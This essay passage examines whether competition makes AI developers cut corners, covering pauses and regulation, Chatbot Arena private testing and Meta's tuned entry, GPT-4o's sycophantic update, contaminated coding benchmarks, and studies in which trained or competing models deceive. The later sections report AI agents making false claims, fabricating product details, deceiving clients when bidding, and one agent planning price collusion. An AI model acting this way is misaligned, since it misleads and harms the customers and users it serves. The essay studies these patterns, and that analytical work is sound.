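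On this record, developers seem to have held back more out of self-interest, informed by real evidence of danger, than out of a willingness to lose the race for safety's sake. A company that slows down when it sees such evidence may therefore speed up again after a period without any.

### Matching pledges

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei wrote that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". He also committed Anthropic to letting independent evaluators work inside the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed with the call and promised to match that commitment, the news agency ANI reported.

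OpenAI followed through about two months later. On 16 November, it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) would assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. The arrangements include a secure place to work on site, a way to settle disputes, and rules on conflicts of interest and publication.

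This is the clearest case of one developer's restraint leading to another's. It is also a step that Askell and colleagues would expect to build trust, since evaluators who can see inside both companies could tell each whether the other is keeping its word. But the companies matched each other on openness, which is a much smaller sacrifice than losing time, and neither promised to stop for as long as the other stopped.

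Under its newest rule, Anthropic waits 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make later models more capable. It exempts safety and security research, and decides for itself which projects qualify. Amodei wants the law to impose a similar wait of 60 to 90 days on every frontier developer, so Anthropic's own wait is about a sixth to a quarter of what it would accept under a common rule. We would expect such a gap if competition were keeping the company from waiting longer, though it calls the rule an experiment and may have other reasons to start small.

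### Would laws do better?

Six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, joined the White House accord of 29 September 2026. The Associated Press reported that they had agreed to "self-police", with internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, so a company that ignores it risks embarrassment at most.

Experience in older industries suggests that self-regulation works better when a public authority backs it. Askell and colleagues compare two American schemes, the nuclear industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations and the chemical industry's Responsible Care. Experts generally consider the nuclear scheme more successful. One likely reason is that it has an agreement with a government regulator that can monitor it and impose penalties.

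Some binding rules for AI already exist. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish a safety framework and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation if they don't follow it. But each developer writes its own framework and may revise it, so a law of this kind can make a company follow its framework without stopping the company from weakening it. The European Union's AI Act goes further by requiring developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, regardless of their own policies. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

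These laws reduce the advantage of rushing, but they don't require anyone to slow down. In May, OpenAI (2026) explained how its practices fit the Californian law and the EU's code of practice, and said that some of them already go beyond what the law requires. For a company in that position, the laws mainly limit the advantage rivals can gain by being less careful.

Amodei's proposals are stricter. As Mynavi News summarises them, developers would have to assess a new frontier model's risks before they start training it, use it internally or release it. The government or approved auditors would test the models, and the authorities could block training or release. Federal law would set a minimum that states could exceed. Companies would stay liable for harm caused by their own negligence, even if they had followed the rules.

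OpenAI made a similar appeal on the same day. Altman called for "limits on how smart superintelligence can get relative to people", which could rise as safety measures and human abilities improved. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* describes the company's plan, in which developers would have to prove they had adequate safeguards before crossing each new capability threshold. The first test would be whether people can monitor the system well enough. OpenAI hopes common rules would keep careful companies from losing business to careless ones, but it doesn't want to end competition.

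A national law wouldn't bind developers abroad. Askell and colleagues also warn that companies can move, which may tempt countries to compete by offering looser rules. Amodei estimates that American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Suppose the lead is nine months, a new generation of models takes six months, and a 90-day wait lengthens this to nine. If Chinese developers still took six months per generation, the lead would be gone after 27 months. This overstates the loss, because the proposed rule would forbid only one use of a new model while other work continued. Still, a waiting period that recurs with every generation would eventually require foreign developers to accept a similar one.

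Experts seem to think that rules of some kind could help. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 experts about 24 risks in late 2025. Competitive dynamics, defined in the survey as a race that makes developers more likely to release unsafe systems, tied for the highest average severity. If companies and governments carried on as before, the experts estimated a 16.6 per cent chance that it would cause a catastrophe within five years, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. With practical countermeasures, the estimate fell to between 5 and 10 per cent. These are opinions given before the events of 2026.

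At the start of December 2026, Anthropic was still delaying its pretraining run, and both companies were asking for common rules while continuing to sell frontier models. Anthropic plans to begin the run in January but says it will wait longer if its safety and security work isn't ready. The new Congress will also take office in January.

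## Do developers tune models to the scores that rank them?

Pausing delays a developer, and its rivals can see it fall behind. Tuning a model to the scores that people use to compare models takes less time and is harder to notice. At least one developer has clearly done this, and others have benefited from scores that overstated what their models could do. It is harder to tell whether competition was the cause, since a developer without competitors could also tune its models to a misleading score.

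### Publishing the best of many scores

Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors enter a request, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. LMArena, which runs the site, uses the votes to score each model. A model that is 100 points ahead of another should win about 64 per cent of the votes between them.

Chatbot Arena let developers test several versions of a model privately and publish the score of only one. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that Meta tested 27 private versions shortly before releasing Llama 4 in April 2025, and that Google tested 10 in the first three months of that year. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, a smaller developer whose models are also ranked on the site.

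Publishing only the best score inflates it even if all versions are equally good. Suppose every version deserves a score of 1,200, but luck in the voting gives each measured score a standard error of 10 points, roughly the precision Singh and colleagues got for their own models. The developer releases the version that scores highest, and the site then collects as many new votes on it as it had before.

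| Versions tested | Expected top score | Expected score after the new votes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| 2 | 1,206 | 1,203 |
| 10 | 1,215 | 1,208 |
| 27 | 1,220 | 1,210 |

The new votes halve the error because they came in after the developer chose the version, so on average they give it its true score of 1,200. LMArena relies on this point to defend itself in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, where it puts the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes and argues that the gain shrinks to nothing as more votes arrive. The figure is plausible, because if voters split about evenly, 3,000 votes give a standard error of about 6 points, and the best of 50 equal versions would gain about 14 points by chance. A model with an 11-point lead over another would win only about 52 per cent of the votes between them.

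A small gain can still matter if many models have similar scores. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one Cohere model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069. Four other models scored between them, so a developer that published only the higher score would have gained four places by luck. LMArena correctly objects that the margins of error overlap, so the scores don't show that one copy is better, but nobody had claimed that it was. If customers look at rank, a small lead in this market brings a large reward, as in the worked contest with a high intensity of competition.

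Larger gains are possible when the versions really differ. Two versions of another Cohere model, both serious candidates for release, scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models ranked between them, though luck could explain much of that gap as well. Singh and colleagues also simulated the effect, but they report the gain inconsistently, as about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. LMArena replies that the gain depends on how much the simulated versions vary, which the researchers chose arbitrarily. Neither number therefore measures what happened on the site.

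If a model's score rises because visitors really prefer its answers, new votes won't remove the gain. LMArena thinks this is good, because a benchmark should help developers find their best model. But it is good only if the answers visitors prefer are also more useful. The programmer Simon Willison was disappointed by the site's response for a different reason. He argued that letting companies test dozens of models and hide all but the best score encourages them to game the ranking, and that the public could have used the hidden scores to judge how well each company builds models.

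### Who gets the votes and the questions

The Arena also gives developers data, because a company can see the visitor requests that go to its models and may use them in training. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4 per cent of this data and Google 19.2 per cent, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, together received 29.7 per cent. Old requests are useful because some are repeated. About 7 per cent of the requests from December 2024 appeared again, word for word, in January.

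To measure how much such data could help, the researchers trained three copies of a small model that differed only in how much of their training data came from the Arena. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult requests from Arena visitors, with another AI model as the judge. The copy trained without Arena data beat a fixed opponent 23.5 per cent of the time, while the copy trained on 70 per cent Arena data won 49.9 per cent of the time. Their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, were 66.5 and 65.9 per cent respectively.

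LMArena points out that this wasn't a test on Chatbot Arena itself, since no people voted. The flat exam score is also weaker evidence of harmful tuning than it looks, because practice at answering chat requests might improve a model's answers without teaching it more facts. The experiment still shows that a developer with more Arena data could make its model do much better on Arena-style questions without improving it generally.

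LMArena denies favouring large companies. It says that any developer may test as many versions as the site has room for, and that it published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024. As a partial remedy, it promised that if a developer has tested more than ten versions at once, it will mark the released model's score as provisional until the model has 2,000 new votes.

### Meta's special entry

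Meta went further than choosing among candidates for release, because the Llama 4 model ranked on the Arena was not the one it released. When Llama 4 came out, a model called Maverick ranked second, just behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Meta's announcement credited the score of 1,417 to an "experimental chat version". In *Initial impressions of Llama 4*, Willison at first mistook this version for the released model, then corrected himself.

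LMArena published more than 2,000 of the contests, in which the experimental version gave longer answers with more formatting and frequent emoticons (The Decoder, 2025). LMArena changed its rules and said that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to voters. Tsai's *LLaMA Gaming AI Benchmarks* reports that the ordinary version came 32nd. The 30-place difference between the two versions is far too large to be luck in the voting.

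Meta had some defence. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the site didn't specifically forbid customised models and that the entry's name included the word "Experimental". Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that it had been "relatively easy" to tune a version for the top of the Arena, and that the released model had no such tuning (quoted in Willison, 2025).

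If so, Meta gave its customers misleading information about the model they could download, but didn't make that model worse to please voters. This harm differs from the one in the worked contest, where effort spent on the proxy leaves less for quality, and it may have taken Meta very little effort to produce.

Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist at the time, later described a wider problem. He told the *Financial Times* that the "results were fudged a little bit" because the team had used different models for different benchmarks. He is an imperfect witness because he was leaving Meta after disagreements over its research and, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models after the first Llama.

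### When users' approval became a reward

Unlike Meta's experimental version, OpenAI's update that made GPT-4o more flattering went into its main product. The update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signals and changed how the model used fresh data and its memory of past conversations. OpenAI said each change had looked beneficial by itself.

Several changes to a model's training can be harmless individually but harmful together. Suppose OpenAI's main training signal scores a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while users' approval scores them 0.5 and 0.9, and the model learns to give the answer with the higher weighted average. If one change gives users' approval 15 per cent of the weight, the frank answer wins by 0.76 to 0.56. If three such changes raise that weight to 45 per cent, the flattering answer wins by 0.68 to 0.67, a problem that testing each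 change alone would miss.

Before the launch, OpenAI staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, and the company's published guidelines for its models discourage sycophancy. Its expert testers were also vaguely uneasy, though some were more concerned about tone and style than about flattery. OpenAI later said that launching was the wrong decision.

The trial with a small group of users was a poor check on this fault. OpenAI's trials measure thumbs ratings, users' preferences between answers and how much people use the model. The company had also used thumbs ratings in training, so a model that had learned to earn them would do well on the trial whether or not it had become more helpful.

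OpenAI corrected the mistake quickly. It completed the release on Friday 25 April 2025 and saw by Sunday that the model wasn't behaving as it should. That night it changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. But OpenAI had about 500 million weekly users, so a fault that lasted a few days could still reach many people.

The company then changed its launch process. It added tests for sycophancy and promised to hold back a model over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even if user trials looked good. It also decided to give more weight to hands-on testing and let some volunteers try certain models early. The first two changes address the fault most directly. Early access might not have exposed it, because the volunteers might have liked the flattery too.

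### Leaked answers and faulty tests

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way to mark them, so its scores don't depend on whether users like the answers. The scores can still mislead people for several reasons, which need different remedies.

| Problem | Effect on the score | How to detect it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Contamination: the model saw the answers in training | Too high | See whether the model can reproduce answers from memory |
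| Faulty tests | Too low if they reject correct work, too high if they accept incomplete work | Ask experts to compare the tests with the tasks |
| Tuning: the developer fits the model, or the software around it, to the benchmark | High on that benchmark but lower elsewhere | Try the model under other conditions |

Contamination and faulty tests both affected SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bugs from public software projects. A model reads a description of the bug and the existing code, then writes a fix. It succeeds if the fix passes tests that the model hasn't seen. OpenAI released the set in 2024, after software engineers had removed many bad problems from an older one, and it became a standard measure of coding ability.

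OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that one of the company's older models often failed to solve. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of the problems. One problem's tests required a function name that the description never mentioned, so a correct fix that used another name would fail.

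About 82 problems, or 16 per cent of the benchmark, are flawed. If none of them could be solved honestly, the highest honest score would be about 84 per cent. The best published score was already 80.9 per cent, up from 74.9 per cent six months earlier.

Some models solved problems partly from memory. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible, and in one case its written reasoning showed that it knew about a later version of the software. Those 31 problems account for 6.2 percentage points, slightly more than the six-month rise in the best score. Memory could therefore explain a rise of that size, although earlier models may have solved some of the same problems.

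OpenAI also had GPT-5 question three models about the benchmark, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. All three could reproduce some original fixes or details of the problems. Google's model reproduced the exact change in one fix when given only the problem's ID number. This doesn't show that any company deliberately trained on the benchmark. The fixes come from public code that many developers train on, so developers would have to take care to exclude them.

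OpenAI recommended another set, SWE-bench Pro, and later withdrew that recommendation too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. Human-supervised AI tools found 200 broken tasks, and a separate group of engineers found 249.

The best model must have passed some of Pro's broken tasks, so faulty tests can't only have lowered scores. It passed 80.3 per cent of all tasks, but even by the lower count of broken tasks, only 72.6 per cent are sound. The broken tasks it passed therefore make up at least 7.7 per cent of the benchmark. Lenient tests can explain some of these passes, because they accept incomplete fixes. A model may also guess an unstated requirement correctly or remember the original fix, though OpenAI found fewer and milder signs of contamination than in SWE-bench Verified.

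### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the organisation ARC Prize, consists of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. GPT-6 Astra's results on it show how much a score can depend on the harness, the software that presents a game to the model and manages what it can remember.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness, which lets a model choose what notes to keep. Astra scored 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's earlier reasoning and condenses long conversations. The Provider Adapter run was also cheaper, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

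The harness can affect a model's score more than the amount of reasoning does. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7 per cent in the Provider Adapter with its extra reasoning switched off. That is 34 points above its score in the Standard harness with the most reasoning.

A customer whose own software preserves a model's reasoning may learn more from Astra's 99.9 per cent than from the 62.7 per cent it got with the Standard harness, so the higher score is not simply inflated. In July 2026, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argued that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored low partly because of the official harness. But it is a mistake to compare models across harnesses. Many people set Astra's 99.9 per cent beside Sol's 7.8 per cent, which came from the Standard harness. TNW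 admits that its first report did this without mentioning the difference.

Other developers' models may benefit just as much. Strands Agents, which makes this kind of software, claims that its harness raised the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 from 30.16 to 99.95 per cent. This needs independent confirmation, but if it is right, the differences between scores in a ranking that mixes harnesses may come mostly from the harnesses.

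### Was rivalry the cause?

A company with no competitors might still train on users' approval to get people to use its product more. It might also let benchmark answers slip into its training data. The GPT-4o update and the contamination of SWE-bench Verified are therefore weak evidence of competitive pressure, especially since carelessness with public code is enough to explain the contamination.

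The Arena is stronger evidence, because a rank is only valuable when there are competitors. A monopolist might want an impressive score to show investors, but it would have little reason to enter a special version in a ranking where it had no rivals.

The timing of releases also suggests that companies were watching one another. Google took first place on the Arena on 14 November 2024 with an experimental Gemini model. OpenAI took it on 20 November, and Google won it back the next day with another version. Singh and colleagues think Google was almost certainly testing several versions at once, since developing a model takes much longer than a week. They infer this from the dates and don't have evidence of why either company chose them. Companies might also release models in the same week because of a conference or the end of a financial quarter.

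LeCun's account comes closest to inside testimony. Heikkilä reports in *Computer scientist Yann LeCun* that ChatGPT's launch caused a scramble at Meta, whose leaders put everything into Llama. Zuckerberg later pressed the team to develop and release models faster. LeCun says that communication broke down and that the team chose safe, proven ideas over new ones. This supports the view that rivalry made the team rush, and that rushing led to a disappointing model. LeCun doesn't say that rivalry also led the team to fudge its results, though it is easy to see why a hurried team with a weak model might do so.

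Comparing developers who face different amounts of competition would give better evidence, and Singh and colleagues offer a rough comparison. Meta and Google tested many private versions, Reka, a small company, tested one, and academic laboratories tested none. That fits the theory, but the large companies also build more models, as LMArena points out, and the academics may not have known that they could test privately. It would be more convincing to follow the same developers before and after a strong rival arrived and see whether their public scores began to rise faster than their results on private tasks, but Singh and colleagues' study wasn't designed to do that.

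Rivalry is thus a likely cause of Meta's special entry and of much of the private testing on the Arena. It is one of several possible causes of the flattery and the contaminated benchmark.

### Who exposed the faults, and did the models improve?

OpenAI stopped publishing its results on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark it had helped to create and on which its models did well, and published evidence that its own model had seen some of the answers. We would not expect a leading developer to do this if competition rewarded only scores. OpenAI had a practical reason to care, because it uses such results in its decisions about safety and release, and inflated scores can mislead a company as well as its customers.

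But The Decoder suggests that calling a benchmark contaminated may also help OpenAI, since contamination can make its rivals' models look better. The best score was also close to the limit set by the flawed problems, so OpenAI had few points left to gain. Its complaint about the ARC-AGI-3 harness was plainly in its interest, because a different harness tripled its score. Developers have more reason to look for faults that lower their scores than for faults that raise them.

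Rivals can supply some of the missing scrutiny. Cohere's researchers began their study of the Arena after noticing that the site showed their model to visitors less often than competing models. They had an interest in the outcome, but they found real weaknesses, and LMArena agreed to change some of its practices.

There is also good evidence that models have made real progress, even though their scores are inflated. On SWE-bench Pro, the best result rose by 57 percentage points in eight months. Broken tasks make up 34 per cent of the benchmark by the engineers' higher count. Even if models had gone from failing all of those to passing all of them, the other tasks would account for at least 23 points of the rise. Some of these other tasks may have leaked or have faults that the audit missed, but these problems would have to be very common to explain the whole increase.

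The rise on ARC-AGI-3 is also hard to dismiss. With the same Standard harness, OpenAI's score rose from 7.8 per cent for Sol to 62.7 per cent for Astra, on games that ARC Prize doesn't fully publish. Astra also needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 per cent of the levels. OpenAI says that Sol had already solved open problems in mathematics, which a model can't do by memorising existing proofs.

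The worked contest holds total effort fixed, but real developers can raise more money, buy more computers and hire more people to win a race. Rivalry may have led them to do that and also given them reasons to exaggerate the results. Customers can benefit from the extra effort even if they can't trust the ranking.

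## Does training a model to win an audience make it less truthful?

Votes on Chatbot Arena show which answers visitors prefer, but not whether training a model to win makes it less honest. *Moloch's Bargain*, by El and Zou (posted in October 2025 and presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026), tested this on small models that wrote advertisements, campaign statements and social media posts. The models usually became less truthful after training, but most of the changes were small. The design also can't separate the effect of competition from that of training on approval.

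### Training on the winners

El and Zou used two open models with about 8 billion parameters each, Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama. The models worked from product descriptions, candidates' biographies and news articles, with instructions to stay faithful to them. The experiment had four steps:

1. The model wrote competing versions of a text.
2. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini played 20 characters, each of whom picked the version they would buy, vote for or like. One of them was Dorothy from Kansas, with her dog Toto.
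3. In one method, the model then trained on the winning versions. In the other, called text feedback, it also learned to predict the characters' comments.
4. Another model checked the trained model's texts for falsehood and harm.

The table shows the percentage of texts that the checking model flagged, averaged over three runs.

| Measure | Model | Before training | Trained on winners | Text feedback |
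| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misrepresentation in sales | Qwen | 0.91 | 1.43 | 1.27 |
| | Llama | 2.28 | 2.41 | 2.60 |
| Disinformation in elections | Qwen | 5.70 | 6.97 | 7.23 |
| | Llama | 5.08 | 6.41 | 6.41 |
| Populism in elections | Qwen | 26.69 | 30.01 | 29.87 |
| | Llama | 23.02 | 24.45 | 24.97 |
| Disinformation on social media | Qwen | 1.66 | 3.97 | 4.79 |
| | Llama | 7.78 | 6.64 | 5.53 |
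| Encouragement of harm on social media | Qwen | 1.60 | 1.69 | 1.86 |
| | Llama | 0.98 | 1.24 | 1.37 |

Across two models and five measures, misconduct rose under both methods in nine of ten cases. The largest change was in Qwen's social media posts, where disinformation rose from 1.66 to 4.79 per cent, the 188.6 per cent increase reported in the paper's abstract. In one example, a news article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing, but the post written after text feedback gave the number as 80.

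Llama's social media posts are the exception. Their rate of disinformation fell by 15 per cent after training on winners and by 29 per cent after text feedback, while engagement rose by 2 to 3 per cent.

### Gains and harms that don't match

The abstract presents the results as three trade-offs, each pairing a gain with a harm. According to the tables in the paper's first version, two of the three combine results from different models or training methods.

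| Bargain in the abstract | Where the gain comes from | Where the harm comes from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sales up 6.3%, deceptive marketing up 14.0% | Llama, trained on winners | Llama, text feedback |
| Votes up 4.9%, disinformation up 22.3%, populism up 12.5% | Llama, text feedback | Qwen, trained on winners |
| Engagement up 7.5%, disinformation up 188.6%, encouragement of harm up 16.3% | Qwen, text feedback | Qwen, text feedback |

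The abstract of the ICML version repeats these mismatched figures. Correcting them wouldn't change the overall finding much. With text feedback, Llama gained 5.9 per cent in sales, with 14.0 per cent more misrepresentation. It gained 4.9 per cent in votes, with 26.2 per cent more disinformation and 8.5 per cent more populism.

Qwen's sales results are a bigger problem for the idea of a bargain. Its misrepresentation rose by 57 per cent after training on winners and by 40 per cent after text feedback, but its sales rose by only 0.1 and 0.5 per cent. If false claims won customers, its sales should have risen more.

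Some of these changes may also be noise. The reported rates are consistent with testing 1,024 texts in each run. If so, Llama misrepresented products in 70 of 3,072 pitches before training and in 80 after text feedback, and chance could easily produce a difference of ten. The rise in Qwen's social media disinformation, from 51 posts to 147, is much too large to be chance. A commenter on Language Log's *"Moloch's bargain"?* mocked the "spurious precision" of figures like 188.6 per cent. The commenter had a point, since "nearly three times as many, from a low base" would have been more informative.

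El and Zou repeated the experiment with characters defined by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a town. The average gains in sales were about twice as large as before, but the harms were less consistent. On average, populism rose by 19 per cent, disinformation in elections didn't change, and encouragement of harm fell by 6 per cent.

This second experiment also gives a reason to doubt the exact size of the largest effect. An untrained model should write the same kind of post whoever judges it, but untrained Qwen's rate of disinformation on social media was 2.70 per cent in this experiment and 1.66 per cent in the first. Text feedback raised the rate to 4.79 per cent both times, which is an increase of 77 per cent in this experiment and 189 per cent in the first.

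### What counted as false

The checks were narrower than labels such as "disinformation" suggest. For elections and social media, the checking model looked for any number or quantitative claim that the source didn't contain. It would count a correct figure from elsewhere as disinformation but miss an invented quotation with no number in it. The populism check looked for phrases such as "take back" and "fight for the people", which can be manipulative but aren't false. Only the sales check covered deception in general, using wording based on American consumer law.

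El and Zou compared the checking model's verdicts with human labels on 100 texts, 20 for each measure. The two mostly agreed, although the model recognised only six of the ten texts that encouraged harm. It wrongly flagged none of the ten honest sales pitches, but a model that wrongly flags one honest pitch in a hundred would have about a 90% chance of making no mistakes on ten. The model flagged so few of untrained Llama's pitches that errors at that rate would make up more than two-fifths of those flagged.

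### Competition or approval?

In El and Zou's experiment, drafts competed with each other, but no seller lost its business or had to respond to a rival's lies. El and Zou also didn't vary how much a small lead was worth. A company with no competitors would be doing much the same thing if it wrote two drafts of every advertisement, asked twenty people which they preferred, and trained its model on the winners.

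The study is therefore evidence about the effects of optimising for approval, which is the kind of training signal OpenAI added when it used thumbs-up ratings for GPT-4o. Competition may still matter because it gives companies a reason to train models this way, but the experiment did not test that link.

The evidence also lacks a comparison model trained on the same number of randomly chosen texts. This matters because extra training can make a model less truthful, whatever the training is for. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) found that models became less truthful after further training on posts from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, but models trained on the same amount of material from Reddit declined to a similar extent. Without the Reddit comparison, the researchers could easily have blamed the decline on the AI agents' posts.

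El and Zou's simulated customers also couldn't look anything up, return a product or remember who had lied to them. The simulation therefore left out the risk of losing repeat business, which gives real sellers a reason to be honest. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might punish invented claims, which would reduce the effect.

### Rival agents with a business to run

Other researchers have made AI agents (models that act over many steps) compete directly. In a game called Vending-Bench Arena, several agents, usually four, each run a vending machine business at the same location for a simulated year. Each starts with $500, sets its own prices and tries to make the most profit. The agents can email, pay and supply one another, and their instructions neither forbid nor encourage deception.

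In *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026) examined 2,583 emails between rivals in 20 of these games, which involved 13 leading models. They classified 12.6 per cent as misaligned, meaning that an email contained a false claim, manipulation, a threat or an attempt to fix prices. With two other models as judges, the figures were 11.5 and 10.4 per cent.

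About 65 per cent of the misaligned emails contained false claims, many of which may have been mistakes. Agents made 137 false claims about payments, all of which they could have checked in their bank records. In 73 per cent of these cases, the agent had read the records within the previous simulated day. The main judge found no stated intention to deceive in any of the 131 false-claim emails for which it had the sender's reasoning. This doesn't rule out deception, because the researchers saw only summaries of the reasoning.

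Collusion, which made up about 21 per cent of the misaligned emails, was more often clearly deliberate. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 planned the approach in its reasoning, then emailed a rival to ask it to join a group of sellers charging $2.50 for snacks and soft drinks and $3.00 for water. Collusion is a different danger from a race to the bottom, because the agents were trying to escape competition at their customers' expense.

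If competitive pressure causes dishonesty, struggling businesses should be less honest. The evidence for this is mixed:

- **Low stock:** this raised the odds of a misaligned email by 58 per cent, enough to turn a 10 per cent chance into about 15 per cent. The link was weaker, and no longer statistically clear, when either of the other models did the judging.
- **Falling revenue:** this had no detectable effect, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a large one.
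- **A rival's conduct:** a recent misaligned email from the same rival raised the odds by 65 per cent.

The last result resembles a race to the bottom, although the odds of a misaligned email from the agents fell by about a tenth with every 30 simulated days.

Li and colleagues compared competing agents with agents working alone, but only on profit. The game also has rounds in which teams compete, but the researchers left these for later work. Comparing emails within a team with emails between teams could show whether agents are less honest with rivals than with partners.

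Deception was much more common when agents had to win a contract. In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave two bidders a client's requirements and private descriptions of their own abilities, costs and timetables. GPT-4o played the client, who saw only what the bidders said. It also separately checked their claims against the private descriptions. Across 50 scenarios and six models, 84 to 94 per cent of each model's sessions with a single proposal contained at least one deceptive claim, although nobody had told the bidders they could deceive. When the researchers gave them permission, the range was 90 to 98 per cent.

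Ying and colleagues then let bidders reflect on one session and revise their own instructions. Where deception was allowed, Qwen's win rate rose from 12 to 56 per cent and its bids became more deceptive. They call deception an evolutionarily stable strategy, which means that once it is common, no rival strategy can displace it, but one revision can't establish that. Nearly every session was already deceptive before the revision, so the deception seems to have come from the models themselves or from the instruction to win.

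*Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) reports similar evidence from a game about managing shared natural resources. Agents announced their next move and then often did something else. The researchers counted 44 per cent of the announcements as dishonest when agents had no permission to lie, and 65 per cent when they had it, though some of those agents may have changed their minds rather than lied.

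### Does fiercer competition make it worse?

Agents in the vending and bidding experiments always had rivals, so the results can't show how much dishonesty the rivalry added. Measuring that would require varying the amount of competition while keeping everything else the same. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) came closest to doing this. In it, AI merchants wrote listings for products from real catalogues. Each merchant saw its rivals' listings but only some of its own product's true attributes. The researchers measured fabrication, which is the share of the attributes a merchant added that the full product record didn't support.

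Yang and colleagues found that fabrication was negligible when a merchant's product was distinctive but rose sharply when several merchants sold the same products. They explain that a merchant with the same goods as its rivals can stand out only by adding claims. Of these experiments' results, this one best supports the view that intense competition makes models less truthful. But their main text gives no rates for the comparison, so the strength of the effect is hard to judge.

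Most of their other tests put explicit pressure on the merchants, either to win at all costs or to match a rival. Six different honesty instructions helped only somewhat:

| Pressure | Fabrication without an honesty instruction | Fabrication with one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Win at all costs | 82–99% | 43–93% |
| Match a rival | 65–88% | 52–83% |

The lowest rates in the first row came from two of the four models when they were warned that fabrication would damage their reputation. With the same warning, the other two had rates of 72 and 81 per cent.

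These percentages overstate how much the merchants knowingly lied. The merchants couldn't see the attributes the researchers had withheld, so everything they added was a guess, even when it turned out to be true. Guessing is still a bad way to describe a product. An order to win no matter what also puts more pressure on merchants than an ordinary market does.

In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tried to simulate a price war in a market where GPT-4o played both buyers and sellers. But the platform set all the prices, so the price war existed only in messages to the sellers. When only ratings protected buyers, sellers averaged between 7.4 and 9.8 counterfeit sales per run, whether the messages were about a price war, higher fees or debt. The differences were smaller than the variation among the five runs, so they don't show that competition is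 worse than other kinds of financial pressure.

A more direct test, which none of these studies ran, would give the same agents no rivals, then one, then several, without changing their instructions or products.

### When buyers can catch a lie

In theory, competition can make sellers more honest if customers can check what they receive. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) describes a market in which experts diagnose a customer's problem and provide either a cheap or an expensive treatment. If customers can see which treatment they got, competition leads experts to charge 3 for the cheap one and 7 for the expensive one. An expert makes a profit of 1 either way, so has no reason to recommend the wrong treatment. An expert whose prices made the wrong treatment more profitable would lose customers.

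Suppose instead that customers can't see the treatment but experts must solve the problem. Every expert then bills for the expensive treatment, at a price of 5, whatever the customer needed. Competition still keeps the average profit at 1. If large and small problems are equally common, customers pay 5 on average in both markets. Competition therefore limits what the experts' dishonesty costs customers, but doesn't make the experts honest.

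Lei and colleagues tested a way to make dishonesty expensive. In their market, a seller earned $4 on a high-quality product, $1 on a low-quality product described honestly, and $6 on a low-quality product sold as high quality. In one version, buyers could only rate sellers. In the other, a seller could also attach a warrant, which staked $8 on the claim of high quality. A buyer could pay $1 to challenge the claim and received the $8 if it was false.

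If buyers challenge a false claim with probability *p*, cheating on a warranted product earns 6 − 8*p* on average. Honest sales of high-quality products earn more when *p* is above a quarter. With warrants available, counterfeit sales fell from 45.8 to 14.0 per run while total sales rose from 357 to 462, so the counterfeit share fell from about 13 to 3 per cent. Sellers' average profits rose from $1,234 to $1,625.

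When the sellers received messages about a price war, warrants only reduced counterfeit sales from 9.8 to 8.0 per run. With warrants, there were 0.0 sales per run under messages about fees and 1.0 under messages about debt. The weak effect under price-war messages is worrying because that condition is the closest to fierce competition, but the result comes from five runs with one model.

The pattern doesn't depend on having AI models play the customers, since it also appeared in at least one experiment with human buyers. Lei and colleagues describe this earlier study, by a group that included Swapneel Mehta, who worked on both. The AI sellers advertised deceptively when they had only their reputation to lose. Warrants reduced the deception and raised honest sellers' profits.

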